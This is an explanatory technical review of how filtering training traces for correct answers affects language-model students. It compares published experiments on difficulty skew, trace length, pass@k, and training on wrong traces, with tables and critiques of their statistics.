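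Tong and colleagues also tested whether the skew matters when every trace is correct. They used a single 7B teacher and the GSM8K and MATH training problems to build three datasets of about 590,000 examples each. The first came from the ordinary filter. For the second, they sampled each problem until it had 40 correct solutions, and for the third, they collected more solutions for harder problems, up to 192 for the hardest. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

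| Student | Ordinary filter | Equal numbers per problem | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker students gained three to five points from the rebalanced data, while the two stronger ones gained one point or less. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger students had already learned most of what they could from these problems. Weighting the data towards hard problems also lowered all four students' scores on the easy GSM8K test by 0.6 to 1.4 points compared with the ordinary filter.

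Results on MATH barely improved when the researchers made sure that every problem in the ordinary dataset had at least one correct solution, so restoring coverage was not enough to get these gains. Hard problems seem to need many examples, and collecting them takes a lot of computing. The team generated about 150 million solutions, which took about 160 days on a single A100 graphics processor.

The number of different problems may matter less than their difficulty. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) got nearly identical results from 500 problems with 128 samples each and 16,000 problems with four samples each.

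### Long traces

Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so a filter that reduces the share of hard problems also reduces the share of long traces. If traces for the three problems in the worked example run to 2,000, 6,000 and 20,000 tokens, the average length before filtering is 9,333 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7,700. After filtering, the average falls to 4,000 and the standard deviation to about 3,600, even though the filter does not favour short traces within any problem.

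Long attempts also fail more often in practice. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected attempts by two teacher models to fix issues in software repositories. Each attempt is a series of turns in which the model reads files, edits code or runs tests. In all four source datasets, the success rate fell as the number of turns rose, and most successful attempts took 20 to 60 turns. Removing failures therefore removed a large share of the longest attempts.

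Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hint Tuning* that losing this tail harms the student. Their method aims to shorten a model's reasoning on easy problems. They had a reasoning model write traces for 1,000 difficult problems, then gave a second model, one without long reasoning, more and more of each trace until it found the right answer. Each training example kept only the part the second model needed. About a third of the examples contained almost no reasoning, and the 38% for the hardest problems kept the full trace.

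They also trained a version on only the 421 traces with correct answers. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 and on HMMT 2025, a student tournament run by Harvard and MIT, with the average length of the reasoning in brackets.

| Training data | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3% (22,000 tokens) | 40.0% (25,800 tokens) |
| All 1,000 traces | 50.0% (7,500 tokens) | 53.3% (15,600 tokens) |
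| The 421 correct traces | 43.3% (8,100 tokens) | 33.3% (9,300 tokens) |

Filtering lowered both scores. Fan and colleagues report that the standard deviation of trace length was about 36,300 tokens in the full set and 8,300 in the correct-only set. They conclude that the filter removed the long, exploratory traces from which a student learns to spend more effort on harder problems. The lengths in the table fit this explanation. The student trained on all traces wrote twice as much on HMMT as on AIME, while the student trained on the correct-only set wrote about the same amount on both.

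The experiment is weak evidence, however, because the filtered set was also less than half the size of the full one. Fan and colleagues did not train a student on 421 traces drawn at random for comparison. When Ho and colleagues used that kind of control, an apparent loss turned out to be a gain.

Each test has only 30 problems, so the differences amount to two problems on AIME and six on HMMT. The untuned scores suggest that the student was Qwen3-4B-Thinking. In the main results for that model, the full method scored 32.7% on HMMT, about 20 points below its score in this comparison. That is almost the same as the 33.3% the filtered version scored here. The untuned model also beat both trained versions on AIME by a wide margin.

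The length figures are uncertain too. The text compares the full set with the correct-only set, but the matching figure's caption describes a different comparison, with traces that appear to come from DeepSeek. A standard deviation of 36,300 implies that the longest trace was at least 72,600 tokens longer than the shortest. Training capped sequences at 32,768 tokens, so the student could not have seen the longest traces in full.

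Ahmad and colleagues found evidence in the other direction when they sorted the reasoning in models' solutions to programming problems into six patterns: backtracking, proposing a new idea, rephrasing the problem, evaluating one's own work, solving a simpler version first, and setting subgoals. The entropy of these patterns was 1.26 in correct solutions and 1.19 in wrong ones. If they used natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to about 3.5 and 3.3 equally common patterns. The difference is small, but it suggests that a filter would keep the traces with slightly more varied reasoning.

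They also compared correct and wrong solutions to the same problem. The correct solutions had more self-evaluation for 58% of problems and more subgoal setting for 58%, and no other pattern differed significantly. On easy problems, backtracking made up 5% of the reasoning in correct solutions and 8% in wrong ones, while on hard problems it made up about 8% in both.

Both findings can hold at once. Among traces for the same problem, the filter may favour those that mix several kinds of reasoning, while across problems it removes the hard ones that need more exploration. In correct solutions, for example, proposing new ideas made up 16% of the reasoning on easy problems and 20% on medium ones.

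Longer traces are not always better training examples. Zhong and colleagues measured the share of steps in a trace that did not closely repeat another step. They trained a 1.5B model on one correct solution per medical question, varying the rule for choosing it. Choosing the most repetitive solutions led to lower accuracy and longer answers than choosing at random. Choosing the least repetitive solutions raised accuracy and shortened answers, but choosing the shortest solutions lowered accuracy.

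### Keeping only problems with mixed outcomes

Some developers use the pass rate to choose problems, keeping those that a model sometimes solves and dropping those it almost always solves or almost always fails. This works only if the dataset has many problems of the first kind. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* describes a dataset in which a 7B mathematics model almost always solved about 40% of the problems and nearly always failed about 18%. The model's wrong answers were almost all the same on some problems and varied widely on others.

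Song and colleagues let their teachers attempt each software issue between 3 and 12 times, kept only the issues with at least one success and one failure, and trained on the successful attempts. The correctness filter already excludes issues that the teachers never solve, so this rule's only added effect is to drop the issues they always solve. Rastogi and colleagues instead kept a tenth of such questions.

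After training on this selection, the student, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 57.8% of the 500 real issues in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 54.2%, or 18 fewer issues, when it trained on successful attempts drawn at random from all issues. Song and colleagues credit the quality of the selected attempts, but both versions trained only on successful ones, so the comparison tests the choice of issues.

That choice also changed where the data came from. Synthetic issues supplied 69% of all successful attempts but only 20% of those that passed every filter, and one of the two synthetic datasets dropped out entirely. Some of the gain may come from training on a larger share of real issues.

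*Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026), a report from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes a stricter rule. The developers sampled at least four responses per prompt and kept only prompts with at least two successes and two failures. They sampled from the model they were training, whereas Song and colleagues measured difficulty by their teachers' results. A problem that a strong teacher always solves can still be hard for the student, so the two methods can select different problems. The XPeng developers do not report a separate gain from their rule.

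The number of attempts strongly affects which problems such rules keep. For a problem with pass rate $\rho$ and $N$ independent attempts, the probability of at least one success and one failure is $1-\rho^N-(1-\rho)^N$. The table gives this probability for the three pass rates from the worked example.

| Pass rate | Mixed result in 3 attempts | Mixed result in 12 attempts | Exactly 2 successes in 4 attempts |
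|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 27% | 72% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | almost 100% | 38% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 46% | 1% |

With few attempts, these rules drop most of the hardest problems along with the easiest, and luck decides which borderline problems remain.

Other tests of selecting problems by difficulty found small gains, or found that including too many hard problems gave worse results. In *HS-STaR* (2025), training only on problems of borderline difficulty beat training on all problems by just 0.2%, and training on either of the other two difficulty groups alone did clearly worse. That experiment trained on pairs of better and worse responses, so the result may not carry over to SFT. *DAST* (2025) compared datasets of equal size and found that a balanced mix of difficulty levels worked better than one with more hard problems.

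Favouring hard problems can also bring in more faulty reasoning. In *AdaSTaR*, sampling more of them increased the number of traces with correct answers but flawed reasoning by 9% on average, so the method adjusts the difficulty to the model's current strength.

Selecting prompts by mixed outcomes can also skew subjects and languages. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) examines reinforcement learning that skips prompts on which all attempts succeed or all fail. The model then practises more on whichever type of problem has more mixed outcomes at that stage of training, even if the types are equally common in the dataset. In one dataset where English mathematics problems far outnumbered Chinese ones, a smaller model seemed to train on more of the Chinese problems, possibly because more of them had mixed outcomes for it.

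## Training with and without the filter

A correctness filter removes hard problems and long traces along with mistakes, so the only way to tell whether it helps the student overall is to train with and without it. Four teams did this and compared the students' scores.

### What each comparison can show

An experimenter can draw both students' training data from the same teacher-written traces, train both on the same number of traces, or train both on traces for the same problems.

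In a comparison with the same *sampling budget*, one student trains on every trace the teacher wrote and another trains only on those that pass the answer check. Fan and colleagues, for example, compared training on 1,000 traces with training on the 421 of them that were correct. Developers face this choice in practice because they have already generated the traces. If the filtered student does better despite its smaller dataset, the wrong traces did more harm than good. If it does worse, the cause could be the missing examples, the missing problems or something useful in the wrong traces.

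Comparing filtered and unfiltered sets of the same size, as in the random-removal control of Ho and colleagues, shows whether a trace that passed the check is more useful than an average one. Refilling the filtered set to the full size takes more sampling, because a teacher with a pass rate of 34% has to write about three traces for each one the filter keeps. Sometimes no amount of sampling can refill the set, as with the 768 correct traces in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*.

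The cleanest test of whether wrong answers do harm is to pair correct and wrong traces for the same problems, but none of the four teams did this.

### The OpenThoughts3 tests

In *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) describe how they tested filters for the OpenThoughts3 dataset. They had DeepSeek-R1 write 63,200 answers to about 3,950 mathematics questions, 16 per question. They applied one filter at a time, drew 31,600 of the remaining answers and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. To compare models at the same dataset size, they trained a control on 31,600 randomly chosen answers. To compare them at the same sampling budget, they trained another on all 63,200. They repeated the procedure with code questions and with science questions, and tested every model on the same eight benchmarks: three in mathematics, three in programming and two in science.

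Two of the filters were meant to detect wrong answers. In GPT verification, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct without a reference answer. In majority consensus, the same model compared all 16 answers to a question and selected those that agreed with the most common one. The remaining filters selected answers by form. One kept the longest eight answers to each question, another kept the shortest eight, and another dropped any answer with a paragraph of more than 750 words. The last used fastText, a simple word-based text classifier, to favour answers that resembled DeepSeek-R1's over those that resembled GPT-4o-mini's.

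The table gives each student's average over the eight benchmarks, in percent, with the standard error in brackets.

| Filter | Mathematics data | Code data | Science data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (63,200 answers) | 41.9 (0.4) | 42.2 (0.5) | 38.3 (0.4) |
| Random removal | 41.6 (0.4) | 39.8 (0.4) | 36.5 (0.4) |
| GPT verification | 40.0 (0.5) | 40.7 (0.4) | 35.6 (0.5) |
| Majority consensus | 41.0 (0.4) | 41.3 (0.5) | 35.7 (0.5) |
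| FastText classifier | 40.7 (0.5) | 42.3 (0.5) | 36.8 (0.4) |
| Longest answers | 40.5 (0.5) | 41.0 (0.4) | 37.5 (0.3) |
| Shortest answers | 41.1 (0.4) | 42.0 (0.5) | 36.2 (0.5) |
| No long paragraphs | 38.0 (0.4) | 30.3 (0.5) | 35.9 (0.5) |

The two control students differed only in the amount of data. Doubling the dataset raised scores by 0.3 points for mathematics, 2.4 for code and 1.8 for science.

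At equal size, the correctness filters had no consistent effect. On mathematics data, GPT verification scored 1.6 points below random removal, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference. On the three mathematics benchmarks alone, the gap was 3.4 points (61.4% against 64.8%). On code data, GPT verification and majority consensus beat random removal by 0.9 and 1.5 points respectively. On science data, both scored slightly below it. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT verification scored half a point below random removal, and majority consensus matched it.

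At the same sampling budget, keeping all the responses was the better choice. Only the classifier on code data produced a student that scored higher than the one trained on unfiltered data, and the 0.1-point gain was well within the noise. For science, the best filter kept the longest answers, but its student still scored 0.8 points lower than the unfiltered one. Guha and colleagues concluded that no filter helped enough to justify the data it removed, and they left filtering out of their pipeline. Training on the full set takes about twice as much computing, though.

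The experiment could detect a harmful filter, since removing answers with long paragraphs lowered the code student's score by 9.5 points compared with random removal. It is a weaker test of correctness filtering as most developers practise it, because no filter used an answer key or unit tests. GPT-4o-mini judged a stronger model's answers unaided, on questions that the team had already selected for difficulty or response length. The reference-free verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected about half of the correct responses on its hardest problems. If GPT-4o-mini made similar mistakes, GPT verification removed many right answers, and its students' results are weak evidence of what a reliable check would do.

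The filters probably didn't remove many whole questions, since a question with 16 answers drops out only if the filter rejects all 16. Losing some questions might not have mattered much. In a separate test with a fixed 31,600 examples, the team compared using one answer per question with using 16 answers each for a sixteenth as many questions. The average scores differed by less than two points in every subject, with more questions doing better for mathematics and more answers doing better for code and science.

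The standard errors may also understate the uncertainty. Guha and colleagues give two averages for a model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's code answers, 42.3 and 38.0, apparently from different training runs. For mathematics, the two averages are 41.6 and 40.6. Gaps of one or two points between filters could also come from variation between training runs.

### Easy and hard training data

In *Klear-Reasoner*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effect of filtering depends on how difficult the training problems are. They used OpenR1-Math-220k, a public mathematics dataset that labels each trace as correct or incorrect. They trained one student on correct traces only and another on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, and made this comparison with easy data, with hard data and with both together. An algorithm chose the examples to be as different from one another as possible.

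| Training data | AIME 2024, correct only / mixed | AIME 2025, correct only / mixed | LiveCodeBench, correct only / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45.00% / 40.22% | 31.25% / 30.63% | 20.79% / 20.07% |
| Hard | 45.63% / 47.29% | 33.13% / 33.54% | 25.81% / 26.88% |
| Both | 44.58% / 42.92% | 32.29% / 32.50% | 24.73% / 23.66% |

Su and colleagues compared a student trained only on correct responses with one trained on a mix of correct and incorrect responses. They report no significant difference when they used easy and hard data together, citing AIME 2025 scores of 32.29% and 32.50%. On easy data alone, the correct-only student scored higher on all three benchmarks, with the largest gap, 4.78 points, on AIME 2024. On hard data alone, the student trained on mixed responses scored higher on all three, by up to 1.66 points.

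"Easy" and "hard" describe the training data, not the test questions. The text is ambiguous on this point, but the AIME 2024 scores rule out the other reading. The correct-only student trained on both kinds of data scored 44.58%, lower than the students trained on easy data alone or hard data alone. If the labels divided the test questions, the combined score would lie between the other two. A model assigned the difficulty labels. Su and colleagues do not state the cut-off between easy and hard, the size of each training set or the share of wrong traces in the mixtures.

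The scores have no error bars, but their uncertainty can be roughly estimated. Each AIME score matches a whole number of correct answers out of 480, or 16 attempts at each of 30 problems. The cited difference on AIME 2025 is a single answer, 155 against 156. The 4.78 points on easy data are 23 answers, and the 1.66 points on hard data are eight. Random variation in the sampled answers alone could give the difference between two such scores a standard error of up to 3.2 points, and retraining the students with a different random seed would add more. The LiveCodeBench gaps are two or three problems out of 279.

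The evidence that keeping incorrect responses helps on hard data is weak. On AIME 2024, the mixed student led by 1.66 points with hard data, but the correct-only student led by the same margin with easy and hard data combined. On LiveCodeBench the two gaps are also equal, at 1.07 points. Su and colleagues treat these differences as insignificant in the combined data but as a finding in the hard data. The evidence on easy data is stronger, though most of it comes from one gap on one benchmark. Agreement in direction across benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the scores in each row come from the same pair of trained students.

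Their explanation is that the contrast with wrong traces helps the model tell valid reasoning from invalid. But there is no obvious way for this to happen in plain SFT, because the loss rewards imitating right and wrong traces alike. A simpler explanation may be that a teacher that fails an easy problem has probably reasoned badly, whereas a failed attempt at a hard problem may contain many sound steps before it goes wrong.

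Based on this result, Su and colleagues kept all 1.5 million responses in their full dataset, including those with incorrect answers, because a model had labelled 88% of the dataset as hard. They did not train a model on filtered data at that scale.

### Code that passes and code that fails

Ahmad and colleagues used much more data and a stricter answer check. They took 445,618 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for problems in CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming tasks with unit tests. To save computing, they ran at most 50 tests per problem, so some faulty programs may have passed. About a third of the solutions, 151,251, passed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on the full set, the solutions that passed, and an equal number that failed.

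| Training data | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All solutions | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.59% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.34% |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.53% |

At the same sampling budget, the filter lowered scores by 7.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.3 on CodeContests. The LiveCodeBench drop is by far the largest effect in the four experiments and equals about 20 of the benchmark's 279 problems. The team averaged 64 attempts per problem in its main evaluation, so luck in the sampled answers probably didn't cause the drop.

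The filter also cut the dataset by two thirds, and no student was trained on 151,251 randomly drawn solutions to measure the effect of size alone. But the student trained on failed solutions had as few examples as the one trained on correct solutions, and it scored within 1.8 points of the student trained on the full set on LiveCodeBench. The loss of examples therefore probably explains only a small part of the 7.1-point gap.

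The rest more likely comes from the problems. Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions came from harder problems than the correct ones. The team had sampled extra solutions for about 4,500 hard CodeContests questions to make up for DeepSeek-R1's low pass rate on hard problems. Filtering for correctness would remove many of these extra solutions, because they are the most likely to fail.

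Comparing correct with failed solutions thus also compares easier with harder problems, so it does not show that training on a wrong solution helps more than training on a correct solution to the same problem. The gap also depended on the benchmark, at 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench but only 0.2 on CodeContests.

Ahmad and colleagues' final dataset contains 736,712 Python solutions to 28,904 questions. They checked that each solution had a reasoning trace and a block of code that parsed as valid Python, but did not remove solutions that failed unit tests. They report that their largest gains came from adding varied and difficult questions.

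### One attempt or many

The scores so far are versions of *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled answer is right, which the teams estimated by averaging over problems and often over repeated attempts. *Pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, matters when a program can check answers cheaply. A developer with good unit tests can sample a hundred programs and keep one that works. If the student solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, then over $M$ problems

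$$\text{pass@}1 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

Equal gains in $p_i$ add equally to pass@1, whatever the starting value. For large $k$, pass@k depends almost entirely on problems with a small $p_i$, and hardly changes when the student improves on problems it already solves fairly often. Raising $p_i$ from 0.6 to 0.7 adds 10 points to the problem's pass@1 and almost nothing to its pass@100. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 adds 1.5 points to pass@1 but 47 points to pass@100.

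A filter can therefore improve one measure and damage the other. Suppose that it makes a student more reliable on a problem it often solves but takes away its examples of a problem it rarely solves:

| | Often-solved problem | Rarely solved problem | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 0.6 | 0.02 | 31% | 93% |
| With filter | 0.7 | 0.005 | 35% | 70% |

This filter looks worth adopting on pass@1 alone, but a developer who could check a hundred answers would reject it. The filter could also leave pass@100 unchanged if it helped on the easy problem without affecting the rarely solved one.

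Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) measured both accuracy and diversity in *Don't Repeat Yourself*. Their method, DRY-SFT, trains a model to give more varied answers. For each programming problem, Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes five solutions in sequence. Each time, it sees its earlier solutions and has to find a different approach. The researchers then fine-tune the same model on each solution without the earlier attempts in the prompt. By default, they don't filter out incorrect solutions.

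In the main experiment, this unfiltered method raised pass@100 on three coding benchmarks, by 10.8 points on HumanEval+, 12.5 on MBPP+ and 12.4 on DS-1000 (data-science tasks), compared with the original model. Pass@1 fell by 2.2, 1.7 and 6.4 points. The trained model was ahead by the second attempt on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ and by the third on DS-1000. Training on five independent samples per problem instead changed pass@100 by only +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points, so the gain came from the variety in the training data.

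The researchers then tested whether a filter would help. They split each benchmark in half, trained on one half and tested on the other with 200 samples per problem. The filtered student trained on the same solutions as the unfiltered one, minus those that failed the benchmark's tests. The researchers did not replace the solutions they removed, so the comparison is at the same sampling budget.

| Benchmark | Solutions kept | pass@1, unfiltered → filtered | pass@100, unfiltered → filtered |
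|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 276 of 410 | 75.7% → 76.7% | 95.6% → 95.7% |
| MBPP+ | 586 of 945 | 65.1% → 67.1% | 88.1% → 87.4% |
| DS-1000 | 689 of 2,500 | 32.0% → 33.6% | 69.6% → 72.8% |

Filtering raised pass@1 by one to two points on all three benchmarks. The 95% confidence intervals only narrowly exclude zero, with lower ends of 0.1 or 0.2 points. Pass@100 barely changed on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ but rose 3.2 points on DS-1000, with an interval from 0.8 to 5.8. All these intervals reflect only the choice of test problems. Fithian and colleagues trained one student per condition, so they could not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

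The filter did not reduce coverage here, even though it discarded 72% of the DS-1000 solutions. One reason may be that the model had to make each solution differ from the previous ones, so the correct solutions left for a problem probably still used different approaches. Failed attempts also stayed in the prompt while the model wrote later solutions, so they influenced the data even when the filter removed them. In ordinary sampling, by contrast, the correct traces for a problem can be nearly identical, as Yuan and colleagues found with their largest model. HumanEval+ also left little room for change, as the unfiltered student already reached 95.6%.

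This experiment differs from the other three in two other ways that favour the filter. The prompts asked for code alone, so the training examples contain no reasoning. The student was also its own teacher, so it could not learn a stronger model's methods from a failed attempt.

### Where the results agree

Studies disagree on whether filtering hurts most on hard problems. Results from Su and colleagues and from Ahmad and colleagues suggest that it does, but Fithian and colleagues saw the largest gain in coverage on DS-1000, the hardest benchmark for their model. The form of the examples may explain the difference. A long trace that ends in a wrong answer can still contain pages of sound reasoning, but a model can learn much less from a short program that fails its tests.

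The four teams agree more on the overall size of the benefit, and none found a large and reliable gain in pass@1 from removing wrong answers. The best-supported gains are the one to two points in the DRY-SFT test. *Klear-Reasoner* reports a larger gain of 4.78 points, but it applies to easy training data and a single benchmark of 30 problems. In every comparison with a correctness filter, the student trained with the wrong answers kept in scored either less than five points below the filtered student or above it. All four teams left the correctness filter out of their final recommended method.

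## Training only on traces with wrong answers

People who filter traces for correctness assume that students learn something useful from right answers and something harmful from wrong ones. One way to test this is to train a student only on traces with wrong answers. If correctness mattered most, this student should gain little or get worse. If it gains almost as much as a student trained on correct traces, most of the gain must come from something that both sets contain.

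The test also gives an idea of how much a filter could add. An unfiltered dataset mixes the two sets, so a student trained on it should score between a student trained only on correct traces and one trained only on wrong traces. If those two scores are one point apart and half of the traces are wrong, filtering can add only about half a point, even if the developer refills the filtered set to its original size.

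In the coding experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the student model did better on LiveCodeBench after training on failed programs than on passing ones, but the failed programs came from harder problems. Other teams have run similar tests on mathematics, with more student models and more controls.

### The 3,000-problem experiment

Yu and colleagues, who also compared small and large sets of problems, ran the most thorough version of this experiment. They drew 3,000 problems at random from DAPO-Math-17K, a public math dataset, and sampled 16 traces for each from Qwen3-4B with its long "thinking" mode switched off. A rule-based checker accepted 22,222 traces and rejected 25,778. They trained one copy of each student model on the accepted traces and another on the rejected ones. The table shows average accuracy on five math tests, with 16 answers per question.

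| Student | Before training | Correct traces only | Wrong traces only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across all runs, including a second set with a different loss, the wrong-only students reached 97.7% of the correct-only students' accuracy and made 94.7% of their gain. The clearest shortfall in the table is Llama's, at 79% of the gain. The wrong set was 16% larger than the correct one, so the wrong-only students had slightly more training.

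Wrong traces did not make the students' answers more varied in any useful way. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem was right (pass@16) was 0.1 to 1.4 points lower for the wrong-only students than for the correct-only ones.

On tests of general knowledge, graduate-level science and programming, the two kinds of student mostly scored within a point of each other, and the largest difference, 1.6 points, favoured wrong traces. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger advantages for wrong-only training in subjects outside the training data.

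Yu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they changed the teacher. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5% after training on correct traces from Gemma3-12B, a model from another family, and 38.4% after training on wrong ones. The gap was somewhat wider with much longer traces from Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, at 46.5% for correct traces and 44.4% for wrong ones. On two newer tests, AIME 2026 and a later version of LiveCodeBench, average scores over four students differed by 0.3 points or less between correct and wrong traces with the standard loss.

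### The behavioural hypothesis

To explain these results, Yu and colleagues divide the content of a trace into *factual knowledge* and *reasoning behaviours*. Factual knowledge covers the conditions of the problem, the rules of the subject and the results of calculations. Reasoning behaviours are habits such as breaking a problem into parts, linking steps and keeping a long derivation going. Their *behavioural hypothesis* is that students trained on long traces mainly learn the behaviours, which help them organise knowledge they already have, though some knowledge transfers too.

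One of their examples asks for the product

$$\frac{8}{4}\cdot\frac{12}{8}\cdot\frac{16}{12}\cdots\frac{2008}{2004}.$$

The correct trace rewrites each factor as $(n+1)/n$, with $n$ running from 1 to 501, cancels the neighbouring terms and gets 502. The wrong trace uses the same method but starts counting at 2, and gets 503/2. Apart from that index, it demonstrates the method just as well. Fan and colleagues explain their own results similarly, arguing that traces with wrong answers still show a student how to break problems down, check intermediate results and correct mistakes.

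The hypothesis predicts that students will not simply memorise the mistakes in their training traces. Yu and colleagues checked this by testing the students on their training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.1% of these before training, 34.6% after training on wrong traces, and 36.4% after training on correct traces. Training on wrong traces therefore made the student much better at problems for which it had seen only wrong answers.

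The makeup of the training data makes this result less surprising. The traces averaged 1,337 tokens, and only a few of those were the final answer. A problem could also have up to 16 wrong traces with different answers, so training did not consistently push the student towards any one wrong answer.

In another test, the team trained each student only on problems it could already solve. Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base attempted each DAPO problem eight times. For each model, the team kept the problems it answered correctly at least seven times, which left 444 for the 8B model and 643 for the 14B model. They then sampled enough traces for these problems to match the size of the main dataset. Both students improved about as much as students trained on 3,000 random problems, so most of the gain did not depend on seeing solutions to problems they could not already solve.

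The cut-off was somewhat loose. A model that solves a problem three quarters of the time still has a 37% chance of solving it at least seven times in eight attempts. The teacher's traces could also have contained better methods than the student's own. The test is therefore good evidence that students don't need unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence that they learn no new mathematics.

Training on science questions gave the hypothesis stronger support. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.6% on the five mathematics tests after training on correct science traces and 43.7% after training on wrong ones. Both scores are at least as high as those of the students trained on mathematics. Facts about science are unlikely to explain the gain of about 25 points in mathematics, so the students were probably learning how to work through a problem at length.

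The team also compared the students' internal activations on 128 mathematics problems. On a standard similarity measure, the correct-only and wrong-only students were nearly identical to each other, but each scored only about 0.4 out of 1 against the untrained model.

The type of trace affected scores far more than its correctness did. With the standard loss, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 22.8% after training on a public dataset of short solutions (426 tokens on average), 42.8% after training on the main experiment's medium-length traces, and 45.6% after training on thinking-mode traces (9,062 tokens on average). These datasets differ in more than length, and training went through the short solutions only once but the medium-length traces three times. Still, the 20-point gap between short and medium-length traces is many times larger than any gap between correct and wrong ones.

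Yu and colleagues also found that long traces need the right loss. Some recent work replaces the standard $-\log p$ for each token with $-p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for that token. Since

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla_\theta(-p),$$

the standard loss pulls a hundred times harder than the alternative on a token with probability 0.01. The alternative did better on the short solutions, by 8.5 to 14.6 points, but worse on the longest traces, by 5.1 to 29.4 points. The researchers think the tokens that students find hard to predict are mostly noise in short solutions, but in long traces they mark turning points, such as a change of approach or the decision to stop. A student that fails to learn these tends to ramble. After training on the longest traces with the alternative loss, Qwen2.5-7B wrote answers of about 29,000 tokens on average, compared with 14,000 under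 the standard loss.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) had earlier reported a similar result for models of about 3 billion parameters playing Countdown, a number game. The models trained on example solutions and then went through reinforcement learning. Those that started from wrong solutions with useful habits, such as backtracking, performed as well in the end as those that started from correct ones. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, though, so it could have repaired any damage from the wrong solutions. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shape of Thought* that the distribution of the training text matters more than its correctness.

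### Wrong traces as extra data

If training on wrong traces works nearly as well as training on correct ones, adding wrong traces should help most when correct ones are scarce. Yu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, starting with 512 to 5,120 correct traces and adding up to five times as many wrong ones. With 512 correct traces alone, the student averaged 20.4% on the five mathematics tests. Adding 2,560 wrong traces raised its average to 26.4%, almost exactly its score when trained on all 22,222 correct traces. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

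The larger dataset also meant more training, which could account for some of the six-point gain. At the study's default batch size of 128, 15 passes through 512 examples give only 60 parameter updates, while the mixed set gives 360. The comparison shows that adding wrong traces is better than adding nothing, which is the choice a developer faces if the teacher rarely gets a problem right.

In the experiment on the number of problems, the team sampled 64,000 traces per condition, drawn from between 500 and 16,000 problems depending on the condition, and kept only those that passed the answer check. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.8% with both 500 and 16,000 problems. Qwen2.5-7B scored 38.9% with 500 problems and 39.0% with 16,000, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 29.1% and 28.8%. The biggest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which scored 28.0% with 500 problems and 26.8% with 16,000.

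This suggests that a filter does little harm by reducing the *number* of problems. But the experiment does not show that losing the hard problems is harmless, because a random set of 500 problems has roughly the same mix of difficulty as the full collection, while a correctness filter removes mainly the hard ones.

### Teachers weaker than their students

The teachers in the main experiment solved about half of the problems. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested teachers that were smaller than their students and often less accurate. (This is a different team from the one that named rejection sampling fine-tuning.) The teachers had already been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, and each wrote one trace for each of the harder problems in the MATH training set. The students then trained on all the traces, only the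 correct ones or only the wrong ones. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests and one science test.

| Student | Teacher | Before training | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

For the 14B student trained on correct traces, the paper's text gives 53.53%, but its five test scores average 53.18%.

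All three students improved a lot when trained only on wrong traces, but they scored 2.9 to 7.0 points higher when trained on correct ones. At the same sampling budget, filtering beat training on all traces by 1.1 to 5.2 points. The 5.2-point gain, for the 7B student, is larger than any gain the four teams in the previous section found.

These gaps are probably partly noise. The students gave one answer per test question, and the average gives the 40 AMC competition questions as much weight as the 500 MATH test questions. AMC alone accounts for more than half of the gap between correct and wrong traces for every student. For the 14B student, the AMC difference is three questions. The 7B student's gap is more reliable because it also appears on the MATH test, where the student scored 79.0% after training on correct traces and 70.2% after training on wrong ones.

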